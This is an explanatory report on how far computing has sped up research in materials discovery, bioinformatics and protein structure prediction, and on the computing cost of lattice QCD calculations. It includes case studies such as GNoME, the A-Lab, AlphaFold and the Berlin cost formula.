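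Property filters come next, fastest first, so that the slow calculations run on only a few candidates. After that the work becomes physical. A chemist has to find starting powders, a temperature and a heating time that produce the compound instead of competing compounds, and then measure whether it has the predicted property. Engineers have to make it in bulk with the same properties in every batch. For an aircraft part or a medical implant, they also have to prove this to a regulator or customer, a step called qualification.

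### From 32 million structures to one compound

*Accelerating computational materials discovery with artificial intelligence and cloud high-performance computing* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) documents an entire search, from candidate structures to laboratory measurements. The team, from Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, was looking for a solid electrolyte, which lets lithium ions through a battery but blocks electrons.

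| Step | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| Swap elements in known crystal structures | 32,598,079 |
| Keep those that machine-learned models predict to be stable | 589,609 |
| Keep electrical insulators with enough lithium | 8,795 |
| Keep those that should withstand battery voltages | 583 |
| Check stability with DFT and simulate the movement of lithium | 147 |
| Remove expensive, stiff or dense materials | 23 |
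| Choose compounds for the laboratory | 4 |
| Obtain the predicted structure | 1 |

The computing took less than 80 hours on about a thousand virtual machines, a rate of more than 100 structures a second. Of the 23 finalists, 18 had compositions that nobody had reported before. The four compounds that went to the laboratory were three finalists and a new crystal form of a known compound, Li₃YCl₆.

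When the chemists tried to make the three that contained lithium but no sodium, they got the long-known form of Li₃YCl₆ each time. The calculations had given that form a much higher energy than the new one. In the real crystal, lithium and yttrium are partly mixed over the same positions, but the DFT calculations could only handle versions in which every atom has a fixed place. Such disorder makes a crystal more stable at high temperatures, and an energy calculated without temperature does not include this effect.

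The fourth compound, Na₂LiYCl₆, did form with the predicted structure. The simulation predicted a conductivity of 0.12 millisiemens per centimetre at room temperature, but the measured value was 0.0022 at 100 °C, where ions move far more easily. Extrapolated to room temperature using the activation energies that the team measured for this family of compounds, the conductivity is less than a thousandth of the prediction. Model error explains only part of this gap, because real samples have grain boundaries and impurities that a simulated crystal lacks. The compound still conducts about 37 times better than its sodium-only parent, but it is a poor battery material.

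Chen and colleagues screened 32 million structures in three days. The search had yielded one new composition, with further laboratory work still under way. They write that few large computational searches have reached laboratory tests, and that useful materials are probably orders of magnitude harder to find than ones that chemists can merely make.

### What the university programme achieved

Smaller searches have sometimes done better. One project trained a model on measurements of about 750 polymers, used it to predict how well about 11,000 others would separate gases, and made two of the most promising. Both beat the previous limit for separating carbon dioxide from methane. The model learned from measurements of the property that mattered, so its predictions were not affected by simulation errors. In another search, for solar cell materials, researchers evaluated 27,000 compounds with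 the help of the Materials Project, made six and found two promising.

The polymer project belonged to DMREF (Designing Materials to Revolutionize and Engineer Our Future), the National Science Foundation's main contribution to the MGI. DMREF funds small university teams that combine theory, simulation and experiment. It had given more than 250 teams over $270 million by the time of the National Academies' review, *NSF Efforts to Achieve the Nation's Vision for the Materials Genome Initiative* (2023).

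The committee called the research groundbreaking and credited DMREF with changing how materials scientists work and train, but it said much less about speed. It judged the programme's impact largely from example projects in highlights and final reports that the teams had supplied, and such examples cannot show whether the average project became faster. The National Academies put the development cycle at 10 to 20 years, the same figure as in 2011, and treated doubling the speed as a goal DMREF had not yet reached. To reach it, the committee wanted closer work with industry, more automated synthesis and extra money for projects close to deployment. It also wanted researchers to publish failed experiments as data, because a model trained on a literature that reports mostly successes cannot learn which compounds are hard to make.

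### Why metals did best

The clearest successes are alloys. NIST says that General Electric used data and computer models to develop new jet-engine alloys in nine years instead of the usual 15, and that the metals in Apple watches took about two years. Friedersdorf and Warren (2025), in *Accelerating Materials Innovation*, also describe alloys for a US Navy aircraft and for US Mint coins that were developed in a fraction of the traditional time. These are selected examples, and nobody knows how long the same alloys would have taken without computers. Still, nine years instead of 15 is 1.7 times as fast, which is close to the initiative's goal.

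Metallurgists had a head start of about fifty years in a method called CALPHAD, short for "calculation of phase diagrams". An alloy is usually a mixture of phases, regions with different crystal structures or compositions, and its strength depends on which phases form and in what amounts. CALPHAD stores a formula for the free energy of each phase. For a simple solid solution it looks like this:

G = Σ xᵢGᵢ + RT Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ + Gₑₓ

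Here xᵢ is the share of element i, Gᵢ is the free energy of the pure element, and RT is again the gas constant times the temperature. The second term accounts for random mixing of the atoms. The last term, Gₑₓ, describes how the elements interact, and specialists fit it to measurements, mostly on alloys of two or three elements. A program then finds the combination of phases with the lowest total free energy, even for an alloy of eight elements that nobody has made.

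This formula already includes temperature and disorder, which caused trouble in the electrolyte search. It also predicts things manufacturers need to know, such as what happens to the alloy during heat treatment. Scott and colleagues heard from industry that good process models are common for metals and less developed for polymer composites and biomaterials. They also found that models are most widely used where the properties of the bulk material largely determine how a product performs. Many new alloys are also similar to old ones, so the fitted formulas require little extrapolation.

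They fail where measurements are missing. Friedersdorf and Warren write that CALPHAD databases cover only a limited part of the possible alloys, and they call acquiring experimental data the critical bottleneck. Friedersdorf directs the council that launched the MGI, so this criticism comes from inside the initiative. Green, Choi and colleagues had already argued in *Fulfilling the promise of the materials genome initiative with high-throughput experimental methodologies* (2017) that progress in simulation had created a need for far more experimental data to test the models. One expert interviewed by Scott and colleagues complained that papers on ion transport in polymers rarely contained everything needed to validate a model, so his company repeatedly had to ask for the experiments.

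### A steel that took nine years

Even with good databases, computers can shorten only part of the work. NIST's *Materials Innovation Case Study* follows Ferrium M54, a steel the company QuesTek designed for the hook shank of the Navy's T-45 aircraft, part of the hook that stops the plane when it lands on a carrier. QuesTek began the project in 2007, before the MGI existed, but used the approach the initiative later promoted.

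The first commercial sale came after four years, and the first full set of hook shanks was ready at the end of 2015, nearly nine years after the start. Design took about eight months of that time, so an instant design would have saved no more than that. Development took 28 months, manufacturing about 54 and deployment 16.

Much of the delay had little to do with metallurgy. QuesTek had to wait for public funding between phases and for gaps in the production schedules of the companies that melted and processed the steel. Machining was also slow, partly because earlier trials had used a softer version of the steel than the finished part did.

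Computation did help in the later stages. The aerospace industry's handbook requires tests on ten production lots before it lists the strength that designers may rely on. QuesTek predicted that strength from three lots and a model, which made the Navy confident enough to pay for three trial hook shanks before formal approval. These shanks lasted more than twice as long in rig tests as parts made of the old steel. QuesTek still had to produce and test the remaining lots.

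### GNoME and the A-Lab

In 2023 two papers in *Nature* seemed to solve the problems of too few candidates and slow synthesis. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Amil Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind described GNoME, a neural network that predicts the energies of crystals. They used it to propose structures, checked the promising ones with DFT and retrained it on the results. They found 2.2 million structures below the previously known convex hull, and about 381,000 of these were still on the hull after it was recalculated to include all the new structures. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of GNoME's structures.

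Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in a 2024 perspective in *Chemistry of Materials* and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements that no manufacturer would use. Google DeepMind stood by its paper and pointed to the hundreds of predicted crystals that others had made. Both sides have a point, since the paper claimed that the crystals were stable according to DFT and never tested whether they were useful. A list of stable crystals is a good starting point for a search, but its length doesn't show how many useful materials the calculations found.

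The other paper came from the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley. Its robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and record how the products scatter X-rays. Software compares this pattern with the one expected for the target compound and chooses another recipe if too little of the target has formed. Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

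In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. About two thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds with disordered atoms, which the software had misidentified as the new, ordered versions that DFT predicted. The same weakness led the electrolyte search to a familiar form of Li₃YCl₆, but in that case the chemists recognised it. Ceder, who runs the lab, accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. *Nature* later published a correction, as Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* recounts.

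The robots did run experiments around the clock. The dispute was about whether the samples they made had been identified correctly. If a laboratory makes samples faster than anyone can reliably identify them, its count of discoveries means little.

### A speed-up that MIT disowned

For a few months there seemed to be good statistical evidence that AI speeds up materials research. In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a large company that had given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for proposing materials, team by team in random order. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more prototypes of new products.

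In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or in the research, asked for the paper to be withdrawn and said that its author was no longer at the university. MIT gave no details, citing student privacy.

The results had been easy to believe because they showed a large gain in discovery that shrank on the way to a product, as someone familiar with the field would expect, and because prominent economists had praised the paper. The paper also appeared to offer a randomised comparison with outcomes counted inside one organisation, which the MGI never had. The 44% figure has no known basis, and without the paper, the case for a speed-up rests on expert estimates and individual success stories.

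### Which stage takes the most time in 2026?

Screening is no longer the slow step. *A Hierarchical Synergistic Deep Learning Framework Integrating Composition, Structure, and Ionic Transport* (2026) describes another search for solid electrolytes, which reduced 30,364,908 structures to 97 candidates. The last filter was a longer simulation. Of the 97 candidates, 94 were halides, the family that Chen and colleagues had also settled on. *Breaking Bottlenecks in Solid Electrolyte Discovery with Large Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026) describes even the Microsoft campaign, which did reach the laboratory, as closer to screening followed by selected tests than to a closed loop.

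Making samples is also getting faster. Scientific American reported in July 2026 that the A-Lab runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, though people still have to verify the results and step in when a rack jams. A new furnace system should let the lab track reactions as they happen, rather than only compare the starting powders with the final product. Friedersdorf and Warren expect such laboratories to supply the missing data needed for better models. If they are right, gains could be much larger in the coming decade than in the last one, and more of them would come from experiments than from screening.

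Most of the time is spent after designers have chosen a composition. In Scott and colleagues' interviews, development was the longest stage, at three years, and the three stages after design took about three quarters of the total time. Production trials and qualification can take even longer for a part that must not fail, and they took half of the nine years that M54 needed. A robot that makes a few grams of powder does little to speed up this stage, because a steelworks still has to fit 12-ton melts into its schedule.

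## Was bioinformatics limited by computing power or by data?

Materials researchers can calculate the properties of far more compounds than they can make and measure. Biologists had the opposite problem after 2008, when new machines began to increase the speed of DNA sequencing much faster than computers were improving. Bioinformatics, the use of computers to store, compare and interpret biological data, was short of computing power for part of that time, but better algorithms made up most of the shortfall. Its greatest success was predicting protein structures, using a program that learned from fifty years of laboratory measurements. Simulating the physics of folding also worked, but only for small proteins that fold quickly.

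### The price of a genome

DNA stores genetic information as a sequence of four kinds of chemical base, and the human genome is about three billion bases long. The Human Genome Project took 13 years and $2.7 billion to read the first human genome, including the cost of developing the technology. Since 2001 the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked the cost of sequencing at the centres it funds and compared it with Moore's law, taken here to mean that computing power doubles every two years. The table makes the same comparison for three periods, using figures from Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*.

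| Period | Cost of a human-sized genome | Cost fell by a factor of | Moore's law gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.1 million | 13 | 8 |
| October 2007 to January 2012 | $7.1 million to $7,666 | 930 | 4 |
| January 2012 to May 2022 | $7,666 to $562 | 14 | 36 |

Sequencing costs began to fall faster than computing costs in January 2008, when the centres switched to machines that read huge numbers of short DNA fragments at once. After 2012 sequencing costs fell more slowly than Moore's law would predict, despite another sharp drop in 2015. Over the whole period, the cost of sequencing fell by a factor of 170,000, compared with about 1,300 for computing.

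The dollar figures are estimates. NHGRI multiplies the cost of sequencing a million bases by the size of the genome and by the number of times a machine must read each base. The required number of reads rose from 6 to 30 because the new machines produced shorter fragments. The figures, including the $562, leave out most of the work after sequencing, such as finding a person's genetic variants and interpreting them.

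GenBank, the main American archive of DNA sequences, was growing quickly long before 2008. According to *Insights from 20 years of bacterial genome sequencing*, it was more than 75,000 times as large in 2005 as in 1982, while Moore's law gives a factor of about 3,000 for those 23 years. *GenBank 2025 update* (Sayers, Cavanaugh and colleagues, 2025) reports that it held 34 trillion bases. NCBI's notice of the October 2026 release gives a headline figure of 60 trillion, although the parts it lists add up to about 65 trillion. Raw output from sequencing machines goes into separate, far larger archives. *The real cost of sequencing* (Muir, Li and colleagues, 2016) put the American one at almost 4,000 trillion bases, and *OReO*, a later paper on compressing such data, puts the public archives at more than 60,000 trillion.

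### Comparing two sequences

When biologists find an unknown gene, they usually look for a similar one that somebody has already studied. The comparison has to allow for letters that mutations have changed, inserted or deleted. Dynamic programming, an exact method from 1970, finds the best alignment by filling in a table with this rule:

F(i, j) = max { F(i−1, j−1) + s, F(i−1, j) − d, F(i, j−1) − d }

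F(i, j) is the best score for aligning the first i letters of one sequence with the first j letters of the other. The program can pair the latest two letters, which adds s (here +1 if they are the same and −1 if they differ). Or it can put one of them opposite a gap, which costs d (here 1). Each cell depends on only three neighbours, so the program never has to list every possible alignment. For the sequences GATC and GAC, the table looks like this:

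| | – | G | A | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| G | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A | −2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| T | −3 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

The best score for the complete sequences is 2, in the bottom right corner. Tracing back the choices that led to it pairs up G, A and C and leaves T opposite a gap.

Aligning two sequences of m and n letters means filling a table of m × n cells, which is easy for two genes but impractical for whole genomes. If a sequencing machine produces fragments of 75 letters, called reads, finding where one read belongs in the human genome takes 75 × 3 billion = 225 billion cells. Covering every base 30 times takes 1.2 billion reads, so a processor that filled a billion cells a second would need about 8,600 years.

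BLAST, a program from 1990, avoids most of this work. It looks for short exact matches, called seeds, and compares the surrounding letters only where it finds one. There are 4¹¹, or about 4.2 million, possible seeds of 11 letters, so each turns up by chance about 700 times in three billion letters. A 75-letter read contains 65 overlapping seeds, which gives roughly 46,000 places to check. Comparing 75 letters at each place takes 3.5 million comparisons instead of 225 billion, plus a quick pass through the genome to find the seeds. Newer programs such as BWA and Bowtie avoid that pass by building an index of the genome once and looking up every read in it.

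This shortcut can make BLAST miss a match. For example, two sequences that differ at every tenth letter are 90% identical but share no stretch of 11 letters.

### Did algorithms keep up with the data?

Muir and colleagues compared four decades of alignment programs on a million simulated 75-letter reads. A series of better algorithms had cut running times at about the rate of Moore's law. Between September 2001 and January 2015, the amount of raw sequence a dollar could buy rose about 120,000-fold, while Moore's law gives only a 100-fold gain for computers. If the programs also became 100 times faster, the two gains would multiply, and biologists could align 10,000 times as much sequence for the same money. On this rough estimate, better algorithms shrank the gap between data and computing from a factor of 1,200 to a factor of 12.

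The remaining gap still limited research. Researchers studying the microbes of the human body had to commission a faster version of BLAST to finish their analyses in a reasonable time. Muir and colleagues also warned that when scientists pool data from many small projects, reprocessing it all uniformly may cost considerably more than sequencing the samples again.

Assembly needs even more computing. When a species has no reference genome, a program has to piece the genome together from overlapping reads. Comparing every pair among 1.2 billion reads would take about 700 million billion comparisons. Assembly programs use indexes to avoid this, but they still need a lot of time and memory. For a few years after 2008, computing may well have been the tightest limit on large genome projects. But it limited the use of data that biologists already had, and more computing could not have replaced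 the sequencing machines.

### Simulating how a protein folds

Protein structure is a clearer test, because some researchers tried to calculate it from physics while others tried to learn it from measurements. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. DNA sequencing reveals the order of the amino acids cheaply, but measuring the shape can take months or years.

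Molecular dynamics, the physical approach, calculates the force on every atom from a set of formulas called a force field, moves the atoms a tiny distance according to Newton's laws, and repeats. Each step covers about two femtoseconds (two millionths of a billionth of a second), so simulating one millisecond takes about 500 billion steps. D. E. Shaw Research built a supercomputer, Anton, specially for this calculation.

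In 2011 the company's researchers used it to fold 12 small proteins. *How fast-folding proteins fold*, by Lindorff-Larsen, Piana and colleagues, describes runs of 100 microseconds to one millisecond in which the proteins repeatedly folded into the shapes measured in the laboratory. A single force field worked for all 12, although they spanned all three major structural classes. This was strong evidence that the physics in the program was nearly right.

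Anton's simulations still depended on measurements. The team had picked that force field after comparing several with experimental data, as Lindorff-Larsen (2011) explained in a talk at Cambridge. The folded shape of many proteins is only slightly more stable than the unfolded chain. *Systematic Validation of Protein Force Fields against Experimental Data* warns that even a minor force-field error could therefore make the wrong shape more stable in a simulation. Anton's long runs made such errors easier to find but could not remove them.

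Speed was also a problem. Anton 3, which Shaw, Adams and colleagues (2021) describe as over 100 times faster than any other available supercomputer, simulates about 100 microseconds of a million atoms' motion per day. At that rate, simulating one second would take 27 years. Molecular dynamics shows how a protein folds and moves, but biologists who only need its final shape have no use for most of those billions of steps.

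### Learning from measured structures

AlphaFold 2, a neural network that Google DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how it folds. John Jumper, who led the project, had worked on Anton and co-wrote *Atomic-Level Characterization of the Structural Dynamics of Proteins* (2010) with Shaw, Maragakis and colleagues.

The network learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures collected since the early 1970s, and it also uses the sequence databases. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes together with a mutation in the other, because the pair still has to fit. In an alignment of the same protein from thousands of species, positions that change together are therefore likely to be close to each other. Cheap sequencing in the 2000s supplied many more sequences for such comparisons.

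The measured structures were far more expensive. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, count about 130,000 unique protein structures and put the cost of a typical one at around $100,000 or more. Measuring them all at that price would cost $13 billion, almost five times the cost of the Human Genome Project, without adjusting for inflation. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, put the cost at $100,000 to $300,000 per structure. They add that an American programme to measure structures in bulk did so for $66,000 to $138,000 each, but fewer than 3% of the proteins it selected ended up in the archive.

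The archive also made a fair test possible. Every two years since 1994, teams in a competition called CASP have predicted structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, so nobody can adjust a program to fit the answers. The main score averages the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions when the predicted and measured structures are overlaid as closely as possible. The assessors regard 90 as equivalent to experimental accuracy. According to Hill and Stein, the winners' average rarely exceeded 40 up to 2016. The first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 nearly 90 in 2020.

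Data alone cannot explain that jump, since every team could use the same public archives. DeepMind had a better network design and the computing power to develop it. Training the final model took about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips, which was beyond many university groups at the time. Researchers have also linked higher protein prediction scores to more computing power. DeepMind's public database grew to over 200 million predicted structures in 2022, but it left out proteins of more than 2,700 amino acids because of limited computing power. Still, DeepMind could not have trained the network without measured structures, and no amount of computing power available in 2020 could have produced those by simulation.

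### What changed in structural biology?

Laboratories kept measuring structures after computers could predict them. Hill and Stein found that researchers deposited experimental structures at least as fast after DeepMind released the first predictions in July 2021 as they had before, and that most of the latest structures in the data came from experiments that started after the release.

One reason is that the predictions are less reliable than they look. In a comparison of about 100 proteins, around 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were in the wrong position. AlphaFold 2 also usually predicts one default shape, while a drug designer may need the protein's shape with a drug molecule attached. Structural biologists might also prefer to keep doing the work they were trained to do, although leading journals still publish their results.

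Researchers use AlphaFold's predictions to speed up their experiments. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, the measured pattern lacks some of the information needed to reconstruct the protein. Researchers usually fill the gap by starting from the known structure of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, crystallographers used this shortcut for just under half of the structures they solved of proteins unlike any in the archive. That share then rose by 21 percentage points. By early 2024, AlphaFold supplied more than half of the starting models that researchers reported for proteins without a close measured relative.

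Other estimates are higher. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimental structures at a 45% to 49% higher rate than a baseline group of structural biologists. Mohnen and Gans compared about 530,000 proteins and estimated that experimental deposits rose by 41% for a protein whose entire structure AlphaFold 2 could predict with confidence.

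These figures are consistent with the flat total. The most productive laboratories were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, and statistical controls may not remove all of that difference. Researchers moving away from other proteins can also produce a relative increase for well-predicted ones. Google DeepMind supported the study by Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, though their organisation, the Innovation Growth Lab, says it kept full control of the method and the report. The total number of structures better measures whether the field as a whole became faster, and so far it has changed little.

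Studies also disagree on whether AlphaFold broadened research. Mohnen and Gans found that additional structures of proteins already in the archive rose by 64%, but first structures of unsolved proteins did not, and structures with new kinds of folds became less common. They worry about the effect on future AI models, which will learn from what experimenters choose to measure now. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, however, found that AlphaFold's users produced more unusual structures.

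AlphaFold's effect on research is better supported outside structural biology. Hill and Stein compared proteins that had no measured structure before AlphaFold with proteins that did. Papers on subjects such as function and disease increased by 16% to 25% more for the proteins without a structure, and the gap reached 35% to 40% by 2024. AlphaFold's structure of the little-known protein Tmem81 helped a team work out how sperm and egg recognise each other in zebrafish, though the team still had to confirm the idea with experiments.

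### From a structure to a drug

Early drug research has not followed, at least in public data. Hill and Stein looked at published tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein and found no shift up to 2024 towards proteins with newly predicted structures. Their estimate is imprecise, and drug companies never publish many of their tests. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found more encouraging signs. Clinical articles were twice as likely to cite papers linked to AlphaFold 2, and patents were also more likely to cite them. But the increase in patent citations was similar for other leading methods in structural biology, and the Innovation Growth Lab itself calls the effect on applied innovation "moderate and mixed".

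A protein's shape is of limited use to a drug company that does not know what the protein does in the body. To find out, biologists disable its gene in cells or animals and watch what goes wrong. Even in SwissProt, a curated database of about 570,000 proteins of particular interest, only 14% of the proteins in Hill and Stein's sample were linked to a paper on anything other than structure between 2017 and 2024.

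Genetic variants pose a similar problem. A person's genome differs from the reference genome at four to five million positions, and finding most of these differences is now routine. Working out which one causes a disease usually takes evidence from other patients, relatives or laboratory tests, and doctors often have to report a "variant of uncertain significance". AlphaFold 2 provides limited help, because DeepMind did not design it to predict the effects of single mutations.

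Animal studies and clinical trials come next. Researchers published the structure of an important HIV enzyme in 1989 and used its shape to design drugs that block it. Regulators approved the first of these, saquinavir, in 1995. This took only six years because they had sped up their reviews during the AIDS epidemic. Hill and Stein say the usual time is 10 to 15 years. By Amdahl's law, skipping a one-year measurement makes a twelve-year programme only 1.09 times as fast. A prediction can help much more than that when nobody has managed to measure the protein.

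### Is biology a simulation science?

Most genomics experiments stayed physical instead of moving into simulation, and they became much cheaper because engineers learned to read many DNA fragments at once. Computers are essential to sequencing, since a 75-letter read is of little use until a program works out where it belongs in the genome. But the program interprets a measurement already made instead of predicting its result. The history of sequencing is therefore better evidence about the effects of making experiments cheaper than about the effects of replacing them.

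Protein structure comes closer, because AlphaFold supplies a result that somebody would otherwise have had to measure. AlphaFold resembles a surrogate model, except that it learned mainly from laboratory results instead of the output of a slower program. It still isn't a simulation in the narrow sense, because it does not follow the folding step by step. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson conclude that AI can enable progress when applied to a clearly defined bottleneck for which data already exist. Structural biologists had spent half a century building their archive, and they had a trusted blind test. Biologists have no comparable archive or test for the functions of genes or the effects of most variants, and computing power alone will not create them.

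## How does lattice QCD turn computing power into physics, and what does a calculation cost?

Computing power is almost the only limit on lattice QCD. Physicists have known the equations since the early 1970s, and they do not need a large archive of measurements. Faster computers reduce every major error in the calculation, but only slowly. According to a formula from 2001, making the grid twice as fine required 128 times as much computing.

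### Why pencil and paper fail for a proton

Quantum chromodynamics (QCD) is the theory of the strong force, which binds quarks into protons, neutrons and hundreds of other particles, known together as hadrons. Quarks carry one of three kinds of charge, called colours, and interact by exchanging gluons. Gluons carry colour too, so they also act on one another. The theory's only adjustable numbers are the strength of the coupling and the masses of the six kinds of quark. Everything else about hadrons should follow from these.

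Physicists usually solve such theories with perturbation theory, starting from particles that do not interact and adding corrections in powers of the coupling strength. In high-energy collisions the coupling is about 0.1, so each correction is much smaller than the last and a few are enough. But the coupling grows as the energy falls. Inside a proton it is around 1, so later corrections are as large as earlier ones.

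The force between a quark and an antiquark does not fade with distance, which is why nobody has ever seen a quark on its own. *Lattice QCD* (Lüscher, 2002) gives simulation results in which the force levels off at about the weight of 17 tonnes. Physicists wrote down QCD more than fifty years ago, but Briceño (2025) notes that they still cannot calculate hadron masses with an analytic method that can be improved step by step.

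### Wilson's grid

In 1974 Kenneth Wilson replaced continuous space and time with a four-dimensional grid. As Ukawa explains in *Kenneth Wilson and lattice QCD* (2015), the quarks sit on the grid points and the gluon field on the links between neighbouring points. Each link holds a 3 × 3 matrix of complex numbers, which describes how colour rotates from one point to the next. A complete set of these matrices, called a configuration, specifies the gluon field at every place and time on the grid.

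In quantum theory, a measurable quantity is an average over all possible configurations. In ordinary time the weights in this average are complex numbers that oscillate and largely cancel. Wilson used imaginary time, a mathematical device that turns the weights of the gluon field into positive numbers, so that they behave like probabilities:

⟨O⟩ = (1/Z) ∫ O(U) · det M(U) · exp(−S(U)) dU

Here U is a configuration and O is the quantity of interest. S is the action of the gluon field, which the program computes by multiplying the matrices around every small square of the grid. The determinant of a huge matrix, det M, accounts for the quarks, and Z makes the weights add up to one.

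Nobody can compute this integral directly. A grid with 32 points in each direction of space and 64 in time has 8.4 million links, and the matrix on each link depends on eight numbers, so the integral has 67 million variables. Trying ten values of each would take 10 to the power of 67 million evaluations, a far worse case of the exponential wall in chemistry.

Around 1979 Michael Creutz, Laurence Jacobs and Claudio Rebbi, as well as Wilson, started to sample configurations at random instead. In the simplest procedure, the program proposes a small change to one link. It accepts the change if the weight rises, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new weight to the old one. After many such updates, configurations appear in proportion to their weights, so a plain average over the sample approximates the integral. The statistical error falls with the square root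 of the number of independent configurations, as Kennedy derives in *Algorithms for Dynamical Fermions* (2006), so one more correct digit takes a hundred times as many.

To find a particle's mass, the program takes a combination of quark fields that matches the particle and calculates how strongly its values at two times, separated by t, are correlated. In imaginary time this correlation falls as exp(−mt), so the rate at which it falls gives the mass m. For example, if the lattice spacing is 0.1 femtometres (fm) and the correlation falls by 38% with each step in time, the mass is about 940 megaelectronvolts (MeV), the mass of a proton.

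The result still describes a coarse grid in a small box, often with quarks heavier than real ones. So physicists repeat the calculation at several grid spacings and extrapolate the results to zero spacing. They also enlarge the box until the answer stops changing, and either lower the quark masses to their real values or extrapolate to them. They set the inputs by matching a few measured hadron masses, and the other hadron masses are predictions.

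### Which errors can a faster computer remove?

*The QCDOC supercomputer*, a paper on a machine built for these calculations, calls lattice QCD "systematically improvable". The machine's designers say that enough computing power can remove the errors from sampling, grid spacing and box size. This is the main difference from density functional theory, where an error in the chosen functional remains however powerful the computer is.

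A shortage of computing power can still force physicists to use a less accurate model. For more than twenty years most of them left out det M, which meant ignoring the quark–antiquark pairs that constantly appear and vanish inside a hadron. De Forcrand, in *Fermionic Monte Carlo algorithms for lattice QCD*, estimated that without det M the computation required grows with the sixth power of the number of grid points along one side. With det M it grows with the twelfth power, if the quarks become lighter as the grid grows. Giusti (2006), in *Light dynamical fermions on the lattice*, warned that nobody could reliably estimate the error from leaving out the pairs.

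Ordinary computers cannot compute some quantities because the calculations use imaginary time, which does not show how a process unfolds. Lüscher's examples include collisions in which two protons produce new particles. Physicists also have to show that different ways of putting quarks on a grid lead to the same answer. Results for the proton's mass agreed well at the time of Jansen's *Lattice QCD* (2008). Those for the pion's decay constant, which determines how fast the particle decays, scattered so much that Jansen called the comparison "rather scary". Settling such disagreements requires more computing and other groups to repeat the work.

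### The Berlin formula

At the field's annual conference in 2001, held in Berlin, several groups estimated what calculations with det M would cost. Lüscher gives the formula that Ukawa presented there, a rough fit to experience with the programs of the time:

cost ≈ 3.3 × (140 MeV / mπ)⁶ × (L / 3 fm)⁵ × (0.1 fm / a)⁷ teraflops-years

This is the computing needed to produce one statistically independent configuration. One teraflops-year is a trillion operations per second for a year. L is the width of the box and a is the grid spacing. The pion is the lightest hadron, and mπ is its mass in the simulation, which depends on the quark masses the physicists choose. The pion's real mass is about 140 MeV.

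Ukawa's own estimates assumed 1,000 configurations. With pions at their real mass, a 3 fm box and a spacing of 0.1 fm, generating these would have taken 3,300 teraflops-years. The Japanese machine CP-PACS, the fastest computer in the world in November 1996, would have needed 5,500 years at its peak speed of 0.6 teraflops.

Halving the lattice spacing multiplies the computing required by 2⁷, or 128. The grid has four dimensions, so it needs 16 times as many points. Onogi (2009), in *Recent Progress in Lattice QCD*, attributes the remaining factor of 8 to equations that take longer to solve, smaller steps and longer runs between independent configurations. Later estimates use an exponent of 6 instead of 7, which makes the total factor 64. One of them is in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* (2012), which extrapolates the growth of lattice calculations far into the future.

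Hardware took about a decade to become that much faster. In Ukawa's list of computers built for lattice QCD, peak speed rose from 0.6 teraflops in 1996 to 500 in 2011, doubling every year and a half. At that rate, a factor of 64 takes nine years and a factor of 128 takes eleven. At the faster rate that Jones gave for computing in general, a thousandfold per decade, those factors would take six and seven years. In many modern versions of the method, the error from the grid falls with the square of the spacing, so the halved spacing that this growth allows cuts the error to a quarter.

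### The Berlin wall

Physicists worried even more about the pion mass, because the computation required grew as its inverse sixth power. Halving the simulated mass took 64 times as much computation, and in 2001 anything below about 300 MeV seemed out of reach. On a graph of computation against pion mass, the curve rose steeply before it reached the pion's real mass, and physicists called this rise the Berlin Wall.

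Simulating light quarks takes a lot of computing because of det M. The matrix M has 12 rows for every grid point, or 25 million rows on the grid described above, and changing a single link affects the entire determinant. Testing one link at a time would therefore take far too long. Hybrid Monte Carlo, the standard method since 1987, changes all the links together. It treats them like moving particles, gives each a random momentum, moves them in small steps under the forces from the gluons and quarks, and then accepts or rejects the final configuration.

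Calculating the force from the quarks requires solving 25 million linear equations at every step. A program solves them by repeatedly improving a guess, and the number of repetitions grows as one over the quark mass. Lighter quarks also require smaller steps and longer runs. Together, these effects made computing time grow as one over the cube of the quark mass. This is equivalent to one over the sixth power of the pion mass, as in the Berlin formula, because the quark mass is proportional to the square of the pion mass.

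Lighter pions also need a larger box because they reach further, and a common rule is to make the box at least four times as wide as that reach. For real pions this means a width of 5.6 fm instead of 3 fm, which increases the computing needed by another factor of 23.

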